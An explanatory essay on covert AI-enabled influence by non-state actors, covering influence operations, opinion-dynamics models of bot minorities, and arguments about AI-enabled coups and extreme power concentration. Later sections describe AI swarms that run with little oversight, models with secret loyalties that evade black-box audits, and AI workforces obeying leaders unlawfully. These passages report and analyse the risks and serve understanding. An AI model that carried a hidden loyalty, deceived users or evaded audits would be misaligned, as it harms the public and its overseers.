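# How non-state actors can use AI to gain hidden power over society

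## What non-state actors, hidden power and power concentration mean

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that a group in Russia had used its chatbot ChatGPT to help run a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. The organisation's local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that Russians directed them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

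The centre was a front organisation, a body that presents itself as independent while someone undisclosed controls it. Front organisations, planted articles and letters under false names are all much older than AI. Researchers call these influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. AI mostly changes their cost. One person with a chatbot can write in a language they do not speak and keep a dozen invented characters going, which used to take an office full of staff.

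Non-state actors are people and organisations outside government, including companies, campaign groups, contractors, wealthy individuals and criminal networks. Governments run many influence operations, and non-state actors can use the same tools. This raises two concerns, hidden power and power concentration. Hidden power is the ability to shape outcomes without the people affected knowing who is doing it, or that anyone is. Power concentration is a lasting shift of control over important decisions to fewer people, with fewer ways for others to check them. Hidden power can exist without power concentration. For example, a company that plants one flattering article deceives its readers but does not shift control over important decisions.

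### Non-state actors by what they control

AI developers and the owners of social media platforms control channels through which people get information. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that they are often the same firms. When developers keep their models closed, outsiders, including governments, cannot inspect them. A channel's owner does not need to pose as anyone else, because it can change what a chatbot answers or which posts a feed puts first, and users see only the result.

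Influence contractors sell influence campaigns as a service. An early example using AI is Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv that used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Facebook, Instagram and X, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

Campaign groups and rich individuals bring money, which they often spend through contractors. Marketing agencies working for the advocacy group Build American AI offered social media personalities deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The group is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, published in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, also reports that a watchdog caught Build American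 AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge.

AI adds to the means that criminal and extremist groups already have, such as coercion or ideology. A gang can threaten a councillor, and an extremist movement has followers who will act unpaid. Singh and Reuel cite a 2024 report in which OpenAI found criminal groups using its models to support cyber operations, though the company judged that the groups gained only incremental capability.

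In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already shape information and coordinate behaviour at scale. That may be a useful way to think about regulation. But with covert influence, calling the AI the actor draws attention away from the person who used it, such as whoever set the fake journalist to work.

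### Why "non-state" is often a guess

A government that wants to deny involvement can hire a private firm that looks from outside like any other company with political clients. OpenAI did not attribute the Russian campaign of October 2026 to a specific actor. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it saw signs of a connection to Politology, a Russian organisation and the reported successor to the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence business. One sign, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, was that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. The operators may have been Politology employees, but a rival or an imitator could also have asked these questions.

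Even a firm link to Politology would not settle whether the operation was state or non-state. Lautman notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over the network. If so, a rich man's private venture has become part of the state, perhaps with many of the same people doing the same work. OpenAI thought that a separate Iranian campaign, disclosed at the same time, looked like the work of a hired commercial actor. Yet The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presents both campaigns as examples of what "state actors" can do. Dark Reading used the label just as loosely in 2024, when its headline called five operations, including Stoic's, state-backed.

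An AI company can tell which country operators come from more easily than who employs them. The Russian operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and hid their location with VPNs, because OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia. None of this identifies who paid them.

Sometimes the client is a known government, while the private firms involved are obscure. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published more than 100 articles in less than a month, apparently so that chatbots would pick them up. An American advertising firm, Piro, runs the institute and Israel pays for it, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Common Dreams reports that Piro does the work as a subcontractor of Havas Media, a French public relations group. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026)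 found no bylines on the reports and only a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page, so a visitor to the site would have had trouble guessing who ran or paid for it.

In many operations, outsiders can establish who does the work but not who pays for it or gives the orders. "Opaque actor" is the safer term for these cases. It means an actor that hides its identity, its funding or who controls it from the people it influences, including a contractor whose client is unknown to outsiders.

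### Power, and what it means for power to be hidden

Most discussions of power start from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition. As Singh and Reuel give it, power is the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able to carry out their own will despite resistance. In this sense, a landlord who gets tenants to pay a higher rent despite their protests has power over them.

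Weber's definition suits open contests. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that researchers who studied only decisions overlooked something at least as important, which they called nondecision-making. This means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and political procedures. For example, the chair of a residents' association may keep a broken lift off the agenda so that the repair never comes to a vote.

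Steven Lukes, a political theorist, added a third dimension of power in 1974. *Introduction*, the opening article of an *IDS Bulletin* issue on power and poverty, lists his three dimensions as decision-making power, non-decision-making power and ideological power. For example, a manager uses decision-making power by ordering weekend shifts over the staff's objections, and non-decision-making power by keeping pay off the agenda of staff meetings. Ideological power is at work once the staff believe that a good employee never asks about pay, and the manager no longer needs to control the agenda.

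John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, reworked these dimensions into visible, hidden and invisible power, terms that campaigners and aid workers now use widely. Visible power is the formal side of politics, as when a town council votes to close a library. Participatory Methods' *Power* summarises hidden power as control over who gets to the decision-making table and what gets on the agenda. A council leader exercises it by settling the budget with two colleagues beforehand and inviting nobody who uses the library. Oxfam's *Power, Poverty and Inequality* quotes a definition of invisible power based on people's often unconscious acceptance of norms as natural, even where those norms seem to work against them. For example, residents who have always assumed that libraries are for other people will not protest when theirs closes.

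Power can be hidden in Gaventa's sense even when everyone knows who holds it, as a town may know its council leader and her habits. With covert uses of AI, power is hidden because either the actor or the act is concealed. Power can be hidden in one of these senses without being hidden in the other. A trade association that openly lobbies under its own name to keep a bill from reaching a vote has hidden power only in Gaventa's sense. If a firm floods a public consultation with invented citizens, it hides its own involvement entirely, but it is working inside the formal procedure, which Gaventa would call visible.

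Hiding who is exerting influence is also different from hiding the influence itself. Someone who reads an article from a front organisation knows that the author is making a case, but is mistaken about who is behind it. If a user asks a chatbot for a neutral summary and gets a slanted one, they may know which company built the chatbot and still not realise they are being persuaded.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for not separating matters that someone covertly keeps off the agenda from matters that stay off because of a general bias in the society. This distinction helps keep the idea of hidden power from becoming too broad. An investigator might find who is behind covert control, but there may be no one behind a general bias, so it would be a mistake to treat every common opinion that happens to suit a rich company as that company's doing.

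Concealed influence is not power under Bachrach and Baratz's definition. For them, a power relationship requires a conflict between two parties in which one understands what the other expects and complies out of fear of a sanction. They class manipulation as a kind of force because it takes away the choice between complying and refusing. Their example of force with hardly any relationship in it is an unknown robber shooting a man in the back. A voter misled by a fake grassroots campaign is more like that man than like a tenant facing a rent rise. Singh and Reuel define power more loosely, as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what another actor does. This definition suits covert influence better, since an actor can alter a result without anyone hearing its demand. But it counts nearly any influence as power, so the question becomes how much power an actor has.

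Bachrach and Baratz measure power by its scope (the range of values it affects), its weight (how strongly it affects them) and its domain (how many people it affects). They also warn against mistaking the instruments of power for power itself, so having a thousand fake accounts does not by itself amount to having power. They add that anticipated reactions can look like power. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes does not have power over Congress merely because they all pass. Similarly, an operation that repeats what its audience already believed does not have power over that audience merely because the audience agrees.

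### Language models, agents and open-weight models

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and an influence operation can use the same model to translate, imitate a tone of voice and draft reports to superiors. In a passage quoted by Antoniuk, OpenAI said that the October 2026 campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some workflows made easier.

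An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Software gives the model a goal, and the model writes out an action, such as opening a page or posting a reply. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. This means an agent can run an online account itself, whereas a chatbot drafts comments for a person to post.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot see what people do with it or cut them off by closing an account. OpenAI could study the Social Research Center's operators because they used a service that OpenAI hosts. If they had run an open-weight model themselves, OpenAI would have had no record of their activity, so no one can tell from its reports how common these operations are.

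### Five steps from content to control

An actor can have the tools, and even use them heavily, and still be far from having power. An operation has to produce content, reach people with it, change their beliefs or behaviour, and through them change decisions. Lasting control over decisions is a fifth step.

Several known operations stalled early. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the International Burke Institute, a Russia-linked research institute that existed largely on paper, had publications, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it, but its posts reached few people. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts connected with Stoic, and only about 2,000 accounts followed the Instagram ones. Reach can also be hard to measure. One outlet that carried the Iranian campaign's articles had nearly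 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles.

Investigators often grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a message that stays within a single community or platform, to 6, for one that triggers a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. The scale is a good guide to how far a message spread, but not to whether people believed it. For example, a government's public denial of a forged recording shows that the recording reached officials, but the denial may also have stopped people from believing it.

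The steps also do not always come in order. Someone who files fake comments with a regulator might change a rule without persuading any members of the public.

Researchers have five main kinds of evidence about all this, and they reach different parts of the sequence.

| Kind of evidence | Steps that researchers can measure with it | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | None directly; a model gives the change in opinion that would follow from its assumptions | Whether real people behave as the model assumes |
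| Experiments | Beliefs or behaviour changed, among people who took part | How many people meet such content in ordinary life |
| Measurements of systems in use | Content produced, people reached | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Case reports | Content produced, people reached, and occasionally a reaction from officials | How many operations escaped notice, and often who the client was |
| Public records of money and lobbying | Spending, and the decisions that followed | What went undeclared, and whether the spending caused the decision |

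No kind of evidence in the table measures lasting control. Researchers would have to track who decides what over several years to observe it, so for now claims about it rely on argument to connect findings about the earlier steps. Combining those findings can mislead. For example, an experiment may find that a chatbot persuades volunteers who read every word, and a case report may count thousands of posts, but multiplying the persuasion rate by the number of posts would not show how many people were persuaded if almost nobody opened them.

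The case reports should also be read with some care, because many come from AI companies with interests of their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-origin campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI depends on, and a related set of accounts had attacked OpenAI by name. The company did report that it found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity, which is some evidence of candour.

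If some of these operations do succeed, cheap AI tools could spread influence to many actors or concentrate it in a few, and evidence is needed to tell which. Small groups can now afford work that once took the budget of a government or a large firm, and Singh and Reuel suggest that in repressive states generative AI could help people get around official propaganda. If many hidden actors pursue conflicting aims, their effects might largely cancel out. But once everybody can produce endless text, producing it is no longer an advantage, and the advantage may pass to whoever owns the models and the feeds, or can pay for the most agents.

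## Formal models of how a few concealed accounts can shift group opinion

Long before chatbots existed, researchers were modelling how a stubborn minority can shift a group's opinion. These models now have a new use because software can play the part of the minority. In the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that coordinated AI agents could change what people think by faking public agreement. Whether a few accounts could do this depends on how people influence one another, and the models make quite different assumptions about that.

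### What an AI swarm is

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, so an account can refer in June to a complaint it posted in March. They pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to how people and platforms react. They need very little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

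Operators of older bot networks set schedules by hand and used rigid scripts to inflate the number of posts and likes, so that a platform's algorithm would show the content to more people. The accounts mostly repeated themselves, which made them easier to detect because detection software looks for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. A swarm whose members write differently and post at different hours would be harder to spot.

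Schroeder and colleagues call the main danger "synthetic consensus". AI agents would join communities that have little contact with each other, push the same conclusion in each community's own language, and like posts that support it. Someone who sees cyclists, parents and shopkeepers all turning against a new bus lane might conclude that nearly everyone opposes it. They might then go along with the apparent majority, or reason that so many different people are unlikely to be wrong.

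Some of the article's claims are based on what has already happened. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training text. The article also reports contrary evidence. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

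Other claims are projections, and the article describes its pathways to harm as conditional. In these projections, one operator could run thousands of personas, swarms may test millions of small variations of a message, and false agreement could appear to bridge political divides. The most extreme projection is that manufactured doubt about courts and electoral commissions might make the public accept a postponed election. The article gives no example of a swarm with all five properties in operation. It argues that AI would succeed where the Internet Research Agency did not because AI removes human limits on cost and speed. However, more output would not help much if the same 1% of users saw most of it.

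### Copying and the voter model

The voter model is one of the simplest models of opinion. Each person holds view A or view B, and at each step a randomly chosen person adopts the view of a random contact. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) added zealots, who never change their own view but whom others can copy. A bot with fixed instructions fits this description well.

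Suppose that everyone can meet everyone else. The number of people moving from B to A in each round is proportional to the number of ordinary members who hold B, multiplied by the number of all participants who hold A, including zealots. Movement from A to B follows the same rule. Ordinary members convert each other at equal rates in both directions, so those moves cancel out and only the zealots affect the balance. The long-run average share of people holding A is

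Z_A / (Z_A + Z_B)

where Z_A and Z_B are the numbers of zealots on each side.

In a forum with 1,000 ordinary members, 20 bots for A and 10 for B, two-thirds of the bots back A, so about 667 members would hold A on average, even though bots are only 3% of the accounts. The share of members holding A would keep fluctuating, typically by about 8 percentage points either way. If no account were permanently committed to B, even a single bot for A would eventually convert everyone.

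The number of ordinary members does not appear in the formula, but it determines how long the shift takes. If every member starts with view B, half of them hold A after about 48 rounds, where a round is long enough for each person to reconsider once on average. With the same 30 bots among a million people, this takes about 46,000 rounds, or more than 120 years at one round a day.

Mobilia and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why democracies never reach unanimity. They found that a few zealots on each side can keep a population of any size near an even split. When they compared their simulations with US presidential election results from 1876 to 2004, the swings looked somewhat similar. This only weakly supports the model, since many other processes would also make vote shares fluctuate around half.

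### Agreement as evidence

When people reach the same conclusion separately, their agreement is a reason to believe it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms would undermine this "wisdom of crowds", which depends on independent judgments. They make the point only in words, but a standard statistical formula puts a number on it. Suppose that n opinions are equally prone to error and that the errors of any two have correlation r. Their average is then as precise as the average of

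n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. Independent errors tend to cancel out as more opinions come in, while a shared error remains however many people repeat it.

With 1,000 opinions and a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 50.95, so the 1,000 opinions count as about 20 independent ones. A million opinions with the same correlation also count as about 20, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is 20.

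A correlation of 0.05 is weak, and it might arise because many people have read the same article. Accounts that follow one operator's instructions are close to perfectly correlated, so 1,000 of them provide about as much information as one opinion. Concealment matters because it hides this correlation. An official can treat 1,000 copies of a trade association's letter as one submission, but may count all 1,000 if the letters are worded differently and signed by invented citizens.

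The formula measures only lost precision, but a swarm also pushes opinion in a chosen direction. Averaging more of its posts would make a reader more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

### Tipping points

In the voter model, each additional bot adds a little influence. In other models, a minority has very little effect until it passes a tipping point, after which it wins over nearly everyone.

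*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. In each interaction, a speaker voices one of the opinions they hold. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except for a committed minority that always says A.

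When everyone can meet everyone, the tipping point comes when committed accounts make up 9.79% of the population. Just below it, about 65% of a very large population continues to hold only B. Smaller groups eventually convert, but the time they take grows exponentially with the size of the group. Above the tipping point, it grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Tipping a forum with 1,000 ordinary members would take about 109 committed accounts. Simulations on sparser networks gave similar results.

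Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They recruited 194 participants online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

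In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other members switched, and in the group with 31% all of them did. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% tipping point is not universal. In their model, it rises with the number of past interactions people remember. The task was also unusually favourable to change, because nobody had a reason to care which name won and everyone gained by matching. People who argue about immigration on a forum have views to defend, and nobody pays them to agree. The researchers acknowledge that such commitments can create resistance. In their simulations, adding a bias towards the existing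 convention only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to overturn it, but they did not test this on people.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models, usually in groups of 24. Pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same letter, and each agent remembered its last few rounds. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The 2% figure came from a population of 48, where it amounts to one agent. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned one convention without any committed agents.

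These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exact figures may differ for current ones. Ashery and colleagues also say they do not treat the models as stand-ins for people. Their results matter more where AI agents deal mainly with each other, including inside a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm's own norms might tip, and its operator could then lose control of it.

Both experiments paired participants at random, which may make it easier for one view to take over. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that chose their own contacts split into camps. When the researchers replaced these contacts with a random or static network, one camp's opinions came to dominate. Andrea Baronchelli co-authored both tipping-point studies and the *Science* article that cites them, so the three are not fully independent sources.

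### Position in a network

People on social media see posts from the accounts they follow and whatever else the platform shows them, so a few well-placed accounts can have a large influence.

*The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) describes a network of 14 people, three of whom hold a certain view. In one arrangement, at least half of the contacts of each of the other 11 people hold the view, because the three who hold it are well connected. If three less connected people hold it instead, this is true of none of the other 11. In an extreme case, 100 people might each follow the same celebrity and nobody else. They would see only the celebrity's opinion, although just one person in 101 holds it.

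A view held by few people can look like the majority view to many, which Lerman and colleagues call the majority illusion. They simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% held a view. In the networks where connections were spread most unequally, 60–80% of people could see the view held by most of their contacts, provided that the best-connected people held it. The effect also depended on well-connected people being linked mainly to poorly connected ones. In a real network of political blogs, a view held by 20% of the blogs could look like the majority view to 60–70% of them. The effect was weaker among users of the news site Digg and among physicists who had written papers together.

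The blog network was real, but the researchers assigned the opinions, so they showed that the illusion could occur there but did not find a case where it had. The same is true of *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024), which uses a well-known network of 34 karate club members. If eight well-placed members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends.

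*On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) explains that some networks allow every member to be under the majority illusion, while in others it can never affect most members. According to *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026), deciding whether a given share of a network's members can be under the illusion is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large network. An operator often doesn't need an exact answer and can simply look for accounts with many followers.

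The majority illusion comes from well-connected accounts, and new fake accounts have few followers. Actors can therefore exploit it more easily if they recruit established accounts, as Build American AI's agencies tried to do on TikTok. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could instead work at the edges of networks, where political mobilisation often begins. They may be right, but the majority illusion does not support their suggestion, because accounts at the edges have few connections.

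*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) studied the effect of network position in a voting game between two parties of 12 players each. For four minutes, each player watched a running poll of a few others and could change their own vote. If a party got more than 60% of the final vote, its members received a payoff of 2 and their opponents 0.5. If neither party did, nobody received anything. Players therefore wanted their own side to win, but preferred losing to deadlock.

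A party does best in this game when many opponents see just enough of its supporters to change their minds. Any more than that are wasted, like surplus votes in a gerrymandered district. To measure this, Stewart and colleagues scored each player by the mix of allies and opponents they could see. A player whose poll showed four allies and two opponents scored 0.67, and one whose poll showed the reverse scored −0.67. The "influence gap" is the difference between the two parties' average scores.

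About 2,500 people played the game. When neither party had an advantage, about half of the games ended in deadlock and the parties split the rest roughly equally. With an influence gap of 0.5, the favoured party won 57% of the vote on average, even though the parties were the same size and every player was visible to the same number of others.

In another version, six of the 24 players were bots that always voted for one party, and the researchers, who could see the whole network, placed them where they would help it most. The bots raised that party's average vote by about three points, to 53%, but it did not win significantly more often. This is evidence that bots can shift a group's vote, but it does not show that a share of bots much smaller than a quarter could do the same.

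Stewart and colleagues also found influence gaps in online discussions before US elections and in six of eight European legislative bodies. Such gaps can arise without manipulation, and finding one does not show that it changed a vote.

### What survives more realistic assumptions

All of these models give a fake account the same influence as a real person in the same position, but people generally trust strangers less than friends. In the voter model, this lower trust alone changes little. If members copy bots only a tenth as readily as they copy each other, both sides' bots lose influence equally and the ratio between them stays the same.

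It matters much more once some real people are stubborn too, because they act as zealots in the model and keep their full influence. People also change their minds for reasons of their own, which *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) represents as a constant tendency to switch sides at random. The table applies the same balance of movements to variations on the 1,000-member forum. Without bots, the long-run average in the last five rows would be 50%.

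| Change to the forum | Long-run share of persuadable members holding A |
|---|---|
| None (20 bots for A, 10 for B) | 66.7% |
| Members copy bots a tenth as readily | 66.7%, but it takes about ten times as long |
| 100 real members on each side never change their minds | 52.2% |
| 100 stubborn members on each side, and members copy bots a tenth as readily | 50.2% |
| Each member has a 1% chance per round of switching sides unprompted | About 60% |
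| The same 1% chance, in a forum with a million members | 50.02% |
| B's side adds ten bots and 100 real members on each side are stubborn | 50% |

Bots still push opinion in their direction in most of these cases, but the claim that a fixed handful can move a population of any size does not hold. The average can also mislead, because with few zealots some populations tend towards one of two distinct states, and the average describes neither. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes this behaviour in versions of the voter model where the chance of switching is not simply proportional to the number of people on the other side.

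The same discount weakens tipping-point effects more, because a minority that falls short of the threshold achieves so little. To make up 25% of a forum with 1,000 real members, an operator needs about 334 accounts. If each account counts for a tenth of a real member, the operator needs more than 3,300. AI might make that many affordable, but they would be difficult to conceal when they outnumber real members three to one.

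Low visibility has much the same effect as low trust. In the voter model, a bot that appears in people's feeds a tenth as often as a real member has about a tenth of the influence of a fully visible bot. Bots could try to compensate by posting constantly. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that very active committed people could tip a population with about a tenth of the numbers needed when committed people were chosen at random. But that model is of conversation, where people who speak more are heard more, while on a platform an account can post constantly without anyone seeing it.

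The network results apply better here because they do not assume that everyone sees everyone. Stewart's players saw only a few others, and the majority illusion needs only a small number of well-connected accounts. Both still require an operator to get accounts in front of the right people. The independence formula matters less to someone who sees only a few opinions. Ten replies with a correlation of 0.05 carry about as much information as seven independent ones. The loss of information is much greater for pollsters, journalists and officials, who count opinions by the thousand and cannot simply ignore strangers.

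If both sides in the voter model have equal numbers of bots, their effects on average opinion cancel out. The group still ends up somewhere different from where it would have been without them, because zealots on both sides hold opinion near an even split and prevent any lasting majority. In simulations by Mobilia and colleagues, two opposing zealots placed side by side largely neutralised each other, and the rest of the population still tended towards agreement. Zealots placed far apart did more to keep the population divided, so rival bots may cancel out less when they operate in separate online communities.

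When Xie's model has committed accounts on both sides, complete agreement is impossible because neither side will give in. Adding an opposing swarm also does not make the opinions people see independent again. Two opposing swarms of 500 accounts each represent only two opinions, but to someone who counts all 1,000 posts, the public appears evenly split.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones. They argue that platforms reward outrage and that honest actors will not use deception. This seems right for a contest between honest and dishonest actors, but two dishonest rivals can use the same tactics. In the voter model, the rival that can run more accounts has the advantage.

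When Stewart and colleagues gave both parties well-placed bots, every game ended in deadlock. None of the players gained from that, but outside a laboratory somebody often would. A company could block a new rule without persuading a majority to oppose it, by running bots on both sides so that the people deciding never agree. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making.

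## Arguments about whether hidden influence leads to concentrated power

A company that uses bots to block one rule has influenced one decision. To concentrate power, it would also have to gain lasting control over later decisions. Several writers argue that AI could let some actors do this, but they describe the role of hidden influence quite differently.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes the most extreme outcome. One actor or a small group uses AI to acquire power, then uses that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A firm that permanently controlled one country's energy policy would have concentrated power but fall far short of this outcome. The paper treats control over information mainly as a way of disempowering people, who cannot properly debate an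 actor's conduct if that actor shapes what they know. This does not explain how the actor gained control or how it keeps it.

### Replacing the people whose cooperation leaders need

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers can refuse orders, and civil servants can stall or talk to journalists. The report argues that advanced AI could remove this check through AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

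The argument about loyal workforces has three premises. AI systems must be able to do the work of soldiers, officials or engineers, institutions must hand that work over to them, and the systems must obey a leader even when doing so breaks the law. Forethought finds the last premise plausible because leaders have real authority and will press for obedience. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal, and a war could leave little time to decide.

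None of this has to be secret. A president could announce that government AI systems will put his directives first, as happens in one of Forethought's scenarios. Hidden influence begins later, when loyal systems produce propaganda or help to target opponents. Loyal systems could also make an influence operation easier to hide. The Social Research Center in Latin America had local employees, any of whom might have become suspicious and gone to the press. An operation staffed entirely by AI agents would avoid the risk of an employee exposing it.

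Exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group seize power even if no army or ministry had automated anything. Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and the first developer to automate its own research might pull far ahead of the rest. Executives at an AI company could demand unrestricted versions of its systems that staff and the public cannot use. The argument also requires the group's systems to be much better than everyone else's at tasks useful for seizing power, such as hacking, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion.

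Hidden influence matters most to this part of the argument. In one scenario, a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI wins landslide elections through targeted influence campaigns, then removes the remaining checks on his power. In another, a group of officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military relies on, and it tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. Because soldiers already trust the adviser, it would create the same false impression of agreement as an AI swarm without thousands of invented people.

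These scenarios show how the steps could fit together without showing that any step is likely. The election scenario, for example, assumes that superior AI can win over voters on a large scale. All three risk factors also depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report. The report analyzes systems that surpass top human experts in the relevant fields.

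Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt such a coup. Among non-state actors, these are mainly executives at the largest AI companies. An influence contractor or a criminal gang has no army to automate and no private access to an unreleased model. If Forethought is right, hidden influence could matter a great deal when a few actors use it, but bring most of the people who practise it no closer to lasting control.

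### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. A chatbot that favours its maker because of an accident of training is biased but not secretly loyal, although a user who noticed the bias might be unable to tell the difference.

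Secret loyalties vary in activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates, from only when a specific trigger appears to whenever the model, which is continually checking, judges that the situation matters to its principal. Action breadth is the range of things the model does once the loyalty is active, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would help the principal.

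Suppose the principal is a property developer. An assistant that praised the developer's new stadium whenever someone asked about it, and otherwise behaved normally, would be narrow in both its actions and its activation. If it used any argument or omission that might help the developer, but only when the stadium came up, its actions would be broad and its activation still narrow. A planning department's assistant that weighed the developer's interests in everything it drafted would be broad in both.

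A narrow loyalty, like a bribe, might sway one decision. A loyalty that is broad on both dimensions could affect many decisions over several years, including ones the principal had not foreseen, which is much closer to lasting control. It is also much harder for the model to carry out, because the model has to work out what would serve its principal in unfamiliar situations without revealing its loyalty.

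Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models. They also mention a publicly deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that black-box tests were poor at detecting such loyalties in small trial models. These results are better evidence that the threat is possible than that it is likely, because small research models are very different from an AI adviser whose secret loyalty survives years of use in a ministry.

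The need for access to a model's development limits who could give it a secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates the technical capability of insiders as high, because they have legitimate access and know the systems. It rates that of terrorists as moderate, with significant limits on money and expertise. In 2025, Forethought judged that secretly doing this to a prominent AI system would be very difficult, because it would take substantial work and someone would probably notice. It worries that this protection will disappear if AI takes over development and few people are left to notice.

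Of the arguments for concentration, this one depends most directly on hidden influence, because the influence is itself the source of power. It requires that someone creates the loyalty, that auditors miss it, and that important institutions or a large part of the public then rely on the model and act on its advice. Reliance matters because a minister who consults several advisers, some human and some running on unrelated models, is harder to steer than one who asks a single assistant about everything.

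### Money and public understanding

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats hidden influence as part of a wider argument. It describes three routes to extreme concentration, which the organisation expects to reinforce each other: power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning anything that erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests.

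Its account of power grabs largely repeats Forethought's, so the two are not independent support. In the economic route, if AI does most of the work, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, productive or content. Elections might continue, but voters would have lost much of their bargaining power. In the most extreme version, one company or country with a lasting monopoly on the best AI grows richer than the rest of the world combined.

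In this argument, hidden influence helps concentrate power by weakening the opposition. Most people, including most who are powerful today, would lose from extreme concentration, so they have good reason to stop it, but they can only do so if they notice it in time. Epistemic interference would delay or divide them while others used wealth or control of institutions to gain power.

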